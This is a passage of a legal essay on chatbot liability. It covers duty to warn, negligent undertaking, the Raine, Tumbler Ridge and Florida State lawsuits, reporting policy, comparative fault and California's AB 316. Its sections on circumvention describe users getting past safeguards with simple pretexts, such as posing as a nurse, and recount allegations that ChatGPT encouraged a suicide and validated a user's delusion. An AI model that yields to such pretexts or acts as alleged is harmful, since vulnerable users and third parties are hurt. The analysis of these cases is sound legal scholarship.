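In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told a psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Poddar later killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Reasonable care might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

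The duty is limited. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and did so soon after the county released him. The court found no duty to warn because the threat did not identify anyone. California's legislature later provided that therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules vary, and some permit therapists to give a warning but do not require it.

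A plaintiff who wants to extend *Tarasoff* to a chatbot company therefore has two problems. The company has not agreed to treat the user, and employees who read a few flagged messages know much less about the user than a therapist knows about a patient after months of sessions. The user may also never identify a victim. The flagged text could be a violent story set in an invented school rather than a statement such as "I am going to shoot my manager on Friday."

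### Negligent undertaking

A company that had no duty to protect anyone can acquire one by starting to do so. The usual statement of this rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies when someone undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. The provider is liable for physical harm caused by its carelessness if at least one of these conditions holds:

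- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on the service.

The clinic example fits this structure, since the developer provides the filter to the clinic and the patient is the third person. But the patient would struggle to meet the first condition, because the same answer would have appeared on the screen without the filter. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist blamed a crash on delays in installing traffic lights, and California's Supreme Court held that failing to reduce an existing risk does not increase it.

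The other conditions depend on what the developer promised. Suppose it promises in its contract that trained staff will read every flag within 24 hours, so the clinic does not assign a nurse to the job. The clinic relied on the promise, and the patient was hurt as a result. If the developer promises only that flags will be "available for review", it fulfils that promise by supplying a queue of flags.

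A company that moderates its own chatbot provides the service directly to its users, and the neighbouring section 323 applies similar conditions to harm they suffer. Scanning conversations for violence is less obviously a service to the public, because the company can say it was enforcing its terms of use.

Section 230 may also limit these claims. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligent undertaking claim because removing posts is a publisher's job, but that it did not bar a claim based on the promise itself. A company can call the police without removing any content, so *Barnes* should be less of an obstacle to a claim that it failed to call them.

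### The flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation system detected their son's crisis, flagging 377 messages for self-harm between September 2024 and 11 April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Of the flagged messages, 181 allegedly scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Raine was 16, that no conversation was ever stopped, and that the last image he uploaded scored 0%.

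The table applies three simple rules to those figures. The monthly averages assume a period of seven months.

| Rule for alerting a reviewer | Alerts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Any self-harm flag | 377 | 54 |
| Score above 50% | 181 | 26 |
| Score above 90% | 23 | 3 |

If the figures are right, even the strictest rule would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to have someone read the conversation. No threshold alone would have caught the last image. A rule that counted earlier flags could have, for example by treating every new message as urgent once an account had five scores above 90%.

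The table cannot show how many other people each rule would have flagged. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and each month one in 1,000 of them sends a message that scores above 90%. Reviewing those 100,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 100 full-time staff. A very large company could afford that, but the "any flag" rule might require many times more staff. Automatic responses, such as showing a crisis line or running a slower check on the whole conversation, cost much less and can have a lower threshold.

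It also matters where the scores came from. The complaint attributes the final score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outsiders can run on saved messages. Scores that the family's lawyers calculated after the death would show what OpenAI could have detected, while scores from OpenAI's own logs would show what its systems did detect. In either case, the complaint mainly describes software, not employees who read the messages, so it is stronger evidence of constructive knowledge than of actual knowledge.

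The Raines do not need *Tarasoff* for most of their case, since they object to what ChatGPT wrote and how OpenAI designed it. The flags help them show that OpenAI had notice of the danger and a practical way to intervene. It would be harder to win a claim that OpenAI should have alerted the parents. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's parents of a suicide risk. Raine's age helps his parents here, as does OpenAI's ability to have stopped the conversation without telling anyone.

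### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Two were family members at home and six were at the local secondary school. Van Rootselaar then died by suicide.

OpenAI admits the basic facts about the account. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the company said systems that scan for misuse had detected the account in June 2025. OpenAI banned it but did not refer it to the police. The company also says Van Rootselaar opened a second account. Sam Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

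The advice employees gave inside the company is less well established. The Next Web (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence scenarios. Some saw signs of imminent risk and recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and a spokesperson later said the company had applied a "higher threshold" for reporting. That statement confirms the standard OpenAI used, but not what each employee had advised.

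Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued in September. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The September complaints also accuse executives of putting OpenAI's public image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province of British Columbia sued in October.

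Employees reportedly read the conversations, saw a possible threat and discussed what to do. If so, the plaintiffs have much better evidence of knowledge than the Raines do. But knowing that a user may be dangerous does not create a duty to warn. In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI argued that it does not have the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). If the conversations named no victim, even a therapist might have escaped liability in California. The eight months between the ban and the attack also make it harder to argue that the danger was imminent in June.

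OpenAI's ban may support a negligent undertaking claim. The company investigated a threat and responded with a ban that protected its own service but nobody in Tumbler Ridge. To use section 324A, the plaintiffs would still need to show that OpenAI had undertaken to protect the public, and either that the ban made things worse or that someone relied on it. They might argue that a ban without a report left the danger in place and made the user harder to watch. OpenAI could reply that leaving the account open would have been no safer.

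OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer versions and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. These numbers are good evidence that the model's safeguards often worked. They may also help the plaintiffs, because account monitoring should be able to detect a pattern of 1,800 refusals for one person.

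The aiding and abetting claim requires more than knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the families of terrorism victims argued that social media companies had helped the Islamic State by letting it use their services. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack, and it found no duty to cut off customers who used the services illegally. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can distinguish the case if they prove that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help, since Twitter only carried what its users wrote. They would still have to show that OpenAI itself, and not just its software, knowingly assisted the shooter.

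No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. In September the company asked the federal court in California to send the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It argued that Canadian courts are "best suited" to questions of local law and policy (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canadian law has no general duty to rescue, but in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court said that businesses serving the public can have special responsibilities, and gave the example of a bar that serves alcohol to drivers. The plaintiffs could compare OpenAI to the bar.

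On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of court papers that quote the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions. She described ChatGPT's responses to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), but she did not rule on duty. If the cases are decided on those responses, the rule about bystanders will matter less.

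### The Florida State University shooting

In a federal suit in Florida, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI also relies on free speech, and in October the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

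In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI cannot as easily argue that it did not know of the danger, because it had banned the account months earlier. In the Florida case, the filter's records could be decisive. If a classifier gave the gunman's messages high scores and nobody read them, the widow could argue that OpenAI should have known. If every score was low, she would do better to claim that the filter was defective, which does not require OpenAI to have known about him.

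Florida precedent is also less favourable to her duty-to-warn argument than California's. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to follow California's *Tarasoff* decision, partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. Florida has since passed laws on when therapists may or must report threats, but those laws do not mention chatbots. OpenAI will argue that if a psychiatrist cannot predict violence after seeing a patient in person, a company cannot predict it from a transcript. She can reply that recognising danger in a detailed plan requires much less prediction than inferring it from a patient's general mood.

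### How OpenAI changed its reporting policy

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it would set up direct contacts with the country's police and keep examining how it assesses "imminent and credible risk". According to the copy of the letter in the AI Incident Database, the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier.

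OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company escalates cases with signs of serious real-world harm, investigates them using structured criteria, and notifies the police if a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that a user does not have to state a target, method and time for the company to notify the police under this policy. The policy can therefore cover threats that would not trigger a therapist's duty in California.

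OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. It has not said how many it made in earlier quarters, how many were mistaken or how many led to an arrest, so the figure does not show whether the new policy works. The company plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that it may pause an account after this happens several times. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), parents with linked accounts already get an alert if OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence.

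Anthropic also reports users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports within six weeks and criticises the company for not publishing a threshold for reporting.

Under Rule 407, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could not use OpenAI's new policy to prove that the company was negligent in June 2025. The policy could matter more in future cases, because a company that publicly says it notifies the police about credible threats makes it easier to argue that it undertook to do so. A school that learns of the policy might rely on it, although few schools would drop their own precautions because of a statement on a company's website.

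### Does liability reward companies for not looking?

If a company is liable only when it ignores a flag, it can avoid liability by not having flags. An invented example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a chatbot would contribute to ten serious injuries a year without monitoring. Monitoring costs $6 million a year and flags eight of the ten cases. Staff prevent six of those injuries but mishandle the other two cases. Each successful claim costs $5 million.

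If the company monitors, it pays $6 million for the system and $10 million for the two mishandled cases. If it does not monitor, it pays nothing, because it never knew of the danger. The rule would therefore leave the company $16 million worse off for reducing injuries from ten to four. *Stratton Oakmont* created much the same problem for services that removed abusive posts.

One reply is to make companies liable for failing to monitor. If a careful company would have prevented all eight injuries, a company that did not monitor could owe $40 million. Monitoring would save it money if it expected to lose more than 40% of such claims, since 40% of $40 million is $16 million. Ordinary negligence law already contains a version of this duty, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about. Courts could strengthen the duty by holding that any provider of a companion chatbot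 must watch for suicidal users. But a duty to monitor everyone would be expensive for small deployers and would require software, and sometimes people, to read many private conversations.

Another reply is to protect companies that act in good faith. Protecting a company from lawsuits by the users it reports makes reporting safer, but on its own it encourages the company to report almost everyone, because it can then be liable only for failing to report. Protecting a company that reviewed a case and reasonably decided not to report it reduces that incentive. In the example, full protection for the two mishandled cases would cut the cost of monitoring to $6 million, and the company would monitor even if it expected to lose only 15% of the claims for not monitoring. But the victims in those two cases would receive nothing.

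Reporting of child sexual abuse material suggests that companies might search for harmful content even when they have no duty to. US law requires online services to report such material once they know of it, but states that they do not have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. The comparison has limits. Software can match known images against a database, which is much easier than deciding whether someone means a threat, and the political and reputational pressure to find abuse images is unusually strong.

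Even a company that would never switch off its monitoring might respond to the threat of liability in less visible ways, such as keeping logs for a shorter time, letting fewer people read flagged conversations or asking employees not to put opinions about "imminent risk" in writing. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are using employees' warnings against OpenAI, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed. Courts can limit this effect by treating a serious internal discussion as evidence of care, even if the resulting decision turned out to be wrong. Liability that does not depend on knowledge, such as strict liability for a defective design, also gives a company less reason to avoid learning about dangers.

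### Privacy and mistaken reports

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague or a parent. If they expect a stranger to read those messages, some will stop asking for help, including people the chatbot might have directed to a doctor. Reporting a user to the police is much more intrusive than having a person review the messages, and it can be dangerous if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

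Because real attackers are so rare, even careful reviewers would report many harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 20 of whom are planning an attack. If reviewers report 15 of the 20 and mistakenly report one in every 100,000 other users, the police would receive 15 correct reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones. With a higher threshold for reporting, reviewers would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more attackers. OpenAI's total of just over 200 referrals in three months suggests a high threshold, but without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell its error rate.

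A report to the authorities can have serious consequences for the user, as one case that OpenAI cites as a success shows. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer says that he is innocent and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or was helping him write a story. A fair referral should include both sides of the conversation.

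The US Stored Communications Act generally stops communication services from revealing the contents of users' messages. It allows them to tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. The act may not cover chatbots at all. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

### The clinic's unread flag

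The flagged methotrexate answer raises few of these difficulties. The danger is in the assistant's own text, so nobody has to predict what the patient will do. The right response is to tell the patient, not the police. The clinic also cannot claim to be a bystander, because its assistant gave the advice to the clinic's own patient.

Reading the queue would have taken little time. If the filter flags about 100 answers a month, most of them harmless, a nurse who spends five minutes on each would need less than 20 minutes a day on average. A daily check would have found the wrong dose after one or two tablets. A court could easily decide that a clinic that chose to flag such answers instead of blocking them had to read the flags.

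The developer's position depends more on the details. It supplied the model that made the error, so the patient has a claim against it whether or not it had promised to read the queue. But it might have thousands of customers and no way to contact this patient. If its staff had opened the flag, a reasonable response would have been to alert the clinic immediately. Privacy is also a reason for the developer to leave reading the queue to the clinic, whose nurses already handle patients' records.

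The choice is harder if the flag concerns the patient's own words. Suppose a patient who has waited three months for an appointment writes, "I could kill that doctor." The doctor is easy to identify, which is one of the conditions for a therapist's duty in California, but the patient is probably just angry. A receptionist who has met the patient may know that, while a reviewer at the developer would not. The clinic could warn the doctor and call the patient before deciding whether to involve the police. If the patient's next message gave a date and mentioned a gun, the clinic should call the police at once.

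## When the user gets around the filter

In one version of the clinic example, the patient knows that methotrexate is a weekly drug. The assistant refuses to help with a higher dose, so the patient poses as a nurse and gets a daily schedule. If the patient sues, the clinic and the developer will argue that the patient caused the injury. Depending on its legal form, that argument could defeat the claim or only reduce the damages.

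### Whether the failure made a difference

The patient must first show factual causation, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. A patient who would have given up if the filter had blocked the schedule for the supposed nurse can show this, but one who had already decided to take a tablet every day and only wanted a chart to tick off probably cannot.

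California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a test that normally includes the same comparison. The leading case is *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which a 12-year-old who could not swim drowned on a trip with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The state's Supreme Court disapproved of the "proximate cause" instruction the jury had been given, partly because jurors might think it meant the cause nearest in time. A chatbot's answer can therefore be a cause even though the user acted last, and it need not be the only or biggest cause.

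*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI will depend largely on causation. Defendants will often argue that the user could have found the same information elsewhere. That argument is stronger when the chatbot provided a fact found in any medical textbook than when it gave the user months of personal encouragement.

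### Foreseeability and intervening causes

A company is liable for harm caused by its mistake only if a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. When someone else's act comes between the mistake and the injury, lawyers call that act an intervening cause. It ends the company's liability only if it was so unexpected that the other person should bear all the responsibility.

A third party's act does not relieve a company of liability if the risk of that act is what made the company's conduct negligent. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction company left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some young men started it and could not stop it, and it ran downhill into a house. California's Supreme Court held the company responsible because it should have expected curious people to tamper with the machine. A company that offers a chatbot has at least as much reason to expect users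 to test its limits.

Suicide is a harder case because American courts traditionally treated it as an intervening act that ended liability. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court explained that a negligent defendant could still be liable if the negligence left the person unable to resist a suicidal impulse, but not if the person could still control it. Families suing chatbot companies can argue that this rule does not suit safeguards against self-harm, because those safeguards are meant to reduce the risk of suicide.

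### When misuse is a complete defence

In product liability law, the equivalent argument is misuse. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a claim only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. For example, a chair maker should expect people to misuse a dining chair by standing on it to change a light bulb.

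The patient's false claim to be a nurse is much closer to ordinary misuse, such as standing on a chair, than to extraordinary misuse. Many nurses ask such questions, so a developer should expect some people to pretend to be nurses. The developer has a better argument against liability if the patient used an obscure technical method that took weeks to find.

### How a user's fault reduces damages

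Even when misuse is foreseeable, comparative fault can reduce the claimant's award. If the patient's losses are $400,000 and a jury finds the patient 30% at fault for lying to the assistant, the award falls to $280,000. At 60% fault, the award in California would be $160,000, because *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) allows claimants to recover even when they bear most of the blame. In the many states that bar claimants who are more than half at fault, the patient would get nothing.

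The same reduction applies to strict liability. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver died after being thrown from a car whose door latch was allegedly defective. There was evidence that he was drunk and had not used the shoulder harness. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could compare his fault with the manufacturer's, although strict liability does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless.

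There is no formula for the percentage. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him to take a lethal mix of drugs. When his mother questioned whether the chatbot was always reliable, he allegedly swore that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right". OpenAI could cite this conversation as evidence that he ignored a sensible doubt, while his parents could argue that he sincerely trusted the product and was trying to be careful by asking it.

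Some courts refuse to reduce damages when the defendant's job was to protect people from themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court would not let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for jumping from a window, because preventing such acts was part of the hospital's duty. Whether a chatbot company has a similar duty is much less clear.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

OpenAI used most of these arguments in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It argued that Adam Raine had caused his own death, at least in part, by misusing ChatGPT in unauthorised or unforeseeable ways, according to NBC News's *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* (2025). The Raines had amended their complaint before this answer, so their replies come partly from the complaint and partly from their lawyers' later statements.

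OpenAI's best-known point is that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Raines do not deny that it gave referrals, but they allege that it then continued the conversation, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help with a suicide note. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's technology, told Tuquero (2025) that mentioning a hotline while continuing to chat "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a message recommending a suicide hotline would probably count as a mention.

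The referrals are evidence that some safeguards worked. They are weaker evidence about causation, since a harmful answer may undo an earlier good one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The Raines cite this as proof that OpenAI knew its safeguards could fail in ordinary use. The paper also reports that some content gets past OpenAI's blocks, usually because a classifier underestimates how severe it is.

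They also call the focus on long conversations a "distraction". They say the main cause was OpenAI's decision to drop its rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm, and allege that the chatbot sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, making safeguards last longer would not have been enough.

Second, OpenAI argues that Raine broke its terms of use. The terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. They also state that people use the service at their "sole risk". Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

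The terms are a weak defence to a claim about a teenager's death:

- California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if they die.
- Since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), manufacturers in California have been unable to use a contract to avoid strict liability to consumers whom a defective product injures.
- A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use.

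Terms can still matter as a warning. In *Walters*, they helped OpenAI because they warned an adult journalist that answers might be inaccurate, which was the problem he encountered. A warning about accuracy does much less to alert a teenager to the risk of becoming dependent on a chatbot or being encouraged to die.

The third point is that Raine got around the safeguards by disguising his intentions. His parents accept that he gave harmless reasons for some questions, but allege that ChatGPT first suggested such a reason to him. They also allege that OpenAI instructed the model to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users what they meant. If a jury believes this, OpenAI will struggle to show that the disguise was unforeseeable. The first allegation also makes Raine look more like someone who accepted a workaround ChatGPT offered than someone who defeated a safeguard.

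An independent test supports the argument that such disguises are predictable. Fortune (2025) reported in August that researchers had overcome a chatbot's warnings by giving a simple pretext. The test shows that the weakness was easy to find, but it came four months after Raine's death, so it does not prove what OpenAI knew at the time.

OpenAI's fourth point is that Raine was at risk before he used ChatGPT. The filing says that he described having suicidal thoughts for several years, and that he told ChatGPT people had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". The complaint itself quotes Raine as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so the parties mainly dispute what this history means.

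American law generally requires defendants to take victims as they find them. A driver who gently hits someone with brittle bones is liable for the fracture, even if most people would have had only a bruise. Raine's vulnerability is therefore no defence if ChatGPT made a real difference, but it could still help OpenAI persuade a jury that he would have died anyway, or that the damages should be lower. One of his parents' lawyers, J. Eli Wade-Scott, told Tuquero that ChatGPT "was the last thing that Adam talked to". The content of those last messages could prove causation, though their timing alone does not.

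Existing risk factors also make the danger more foreseeable, because a company with many vulnerable users cannot easily treat one of them as an exception. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

Both sides have selected excerpts from a very long record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint left out important context, and notes that it gave the court the transcripts under seal. A jury could view causation differently after reading the full conversations than after reading either side's excerpts.

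### The misuse defence for four kinds of user

The defence is strongest against a determined adult wrongdoer. Suppose a man spends a week getting around a chatbot's safeguards to learn how to make an explosive. He plans to use it on a neighbour's empty car, but it injures his hand. He understood the danger, intended a crime and persisted through several refusals. A jury could assign him almost all of the fault or find that his conduct was the sole cause of the injury. California also bars people from recovering damages for negligence if they were injured while committing a felony and were convicted of it.

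The argument that the user was partly at fault is much weaker against a distressed minor. California compares a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. A 16-year-old may understand that a false explanation will get past a warning, so a court could reduce the damages somewhat. But a teenager in crisis is less able to judge the danger, and the company should expect such users on a general-purpose chatbot. In California, even a large share of fault would reduce the damages but not eliminate them.

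A user who rephrases a blocked question once has done little wrong. Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant whether wine is safe with methotrexate, and the filter blocks the answer. The patient rewords the question honestly, gets a wrong answer and suffers liver damage. In the earlier example with a million outputs, 84% of the filter's blocks were mistakes, so a user of such a filter can reasonably assume that a block was a mistake. Calling the rewording circumvention would blame users for responding sensibly to the filter's errors. The patient's share of the fault should be small or zero, unless the assistant had clearly explained that the subject was dangerous.

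If the victim is a stranger, the company cannot reduce the award by arguing that the victim misused the chatbot, because the misuse was the user's. The stranger also never accepted any terms and had no chance to heed a warning. The company can still argue that the user's act was an unforeseeable intervening cause, or that it had no duty to protect the stranger.

The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* is a victim of this kind. She alleges that a 53-year-old entrepreneur became dangerous after GPT-4o reinforced his delusion that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea. Her *Complaint* (2026) argues that the model validated whatever he told it, so the case concerns a chatbot that agreed too readily rather than a user who got around its safeguards. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she asked the court to make OpenAI cut off his access and tell her if he tried to return. OpenAI's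 terms may allow it to ban him, but they are not a defence to her claim.

### Should deliberate circumvention end the company's liability?

In an interview in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, argued that it is "hard to justify" holding companies liable if they had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvented them. The user chose to create the risk and was in the best position to avoid it. No filter can stop everyone, and a company that had to pay for every successful evasion would probably block many more harmless answers.

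The main objection is that a filter has to withstand people who try to get around it. A filter that stopped only people who openly stated a harmful purpose would offer little protection against those who hid it. A lock maker is not liable for every burglary, but a front-door lock that opens with a butter knife is defective, even though only a burglar would open it that way. Developers already design filters to resist evasion, as Anthropic did with its input classifier.

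These positions are closer than they appear, because Miers's argument applies only to companies with reasonable safeguards. The disagreement is about how much resistance to evasion is reasonable. A good test would be how much effort the user needed. A company whose filter largely withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks, as Anthropic's did, has a strong case for blaming the rare person who succeeds. That case is weak if one false sentence is enough to get past the filter, particularly if the same trick has circulated publicly for months.

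The nature of the harm should matter too. It may be reasonable for a filter against rude jokes to be easy to get around, but not for one that protects patients from fatal doses.

By this standard, the patient who posed as a nurse should lose some of the damages but not the whole claim. The lie was deliberate, and the patient knew that the drug was a weekly one. But the lie took only one message and came after a refusal. If both requests were in the same conversation, a filter that checked the whole exchange could have detected the switch from patient to nurse. The companies would have a stronger defence if the patient had made the second request from a new account, because it would then have looked like an ordinary question from a professional.

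OpenAI and the Raines also disagree about whether ChatGPT's safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before its release. The Raines allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Internal test records could settle much of this, including whether testers tried simple pretexts and what managers did with the results.

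### California's AB 316

A company might also try to blame the AI system itself. Air Canada did this after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded.

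California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability and would exclude arguments about user error. The legislature added the clause on comparative fault in September 2025, which made that objection much weaker. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates the rule with a company that fails to test its navigation software for road closures. A car using the software speeds up at a closure and hits a pedestrian. The company cannot escape liability by saying that the AI decided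 to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to prove that the design or testing was at fault.

Under AB 316, the developer in the clinic example could not argue that the model acted autonomously in accepting the nurse story. The developer could still argue that the patient lied, that the lie was hard to foresee, or that the patient would have taken the tablets anyway. AB 316 therefore has almost no effect on the arguments about circumvention.

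The line is less clear if the developer says that nobody can predict what a language model will write. That sounds like the forbidden defence, but it is also evidence about foreseeability, which the statute allows. The patient could reply, with good reason, that a developer that knows its model is unpredictable can foresee that the model will sometimes give a dangerous answer, even if the developer cannot foresee which one.

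The Raines sued before AB 316 took effect, and California courts usually presume that new statutes do not apply to earlier conduct. The timing may make little difference, because OpenAI reportedly blames Raine and other people in its defence, not an autonomous machine.

An appeals court in Hamm, Germany, has reached a similar result without a special statute. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case, in which two doctors' website chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

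### When users are liable themselves

AB 316 also covers people who use AI, so a user who harms someone cannot argue in defense that the chatbot acted autonomously either. Users are most clearly liable when they intend the harm. Someone who evades a filter to write a fraudulent message is liable to its victims, whether or not the developer is also at fault. The developer may also sue the user for breaking its terms of service, although few users could pay a large award.

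A user can also be liable for carelessly relying on an answer. If a nurse at the clinic copies the daily methotrexate dose into a patient's chart without checking it, the patient can sue for malpractice. The nurse's training makes the mistake harder to excuse than a patient's. Professionals may face penalties even if nobody is injured. For example, a court sanctioned two New York lawyers for relying on case citations that a chatbot had invented.

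A user who publishes an output takes on a separate risk, because under ordinary defamation law a person who repeats a false accusation can be liable as if they had made it. Frederick Riehl, the journalist in *Walters*, avoided this risk by checking ChatGPT's summary and not publishing it. A patient who printed the assistant's accusation against the doctor and posted it on the clinic's noticeboard would face it.

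The result could differ if the patient posted the accusation online. Section 230 protects users as well as services, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted another person's article. The patient could argue that the accusation also came from someone else, the developer whose model wrote it. If a court agreed, the doctor might be able to sue the developer but not the patient. The patient would lose that protection by telling the assistant what to allege or by adding new false details to the post.

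## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and filter supplier

A user's own fault can reduce an award, but the companies still have to divide what remains. First, the victim establishes which companies are liable and collects the money. Then the companies settle the final shares among themselves, sometimes in a second lawsuit and sometimes under an existing contract. A company that owes the victim the full award can therefore recover all of it from the others.

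### Joint liability, contribution and indemnity

Under joint and several liability, each liable company owes the victim the whole award. The victim can collect it from whichever company has money, but only once. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim bears the loss if one of them cannot pay.

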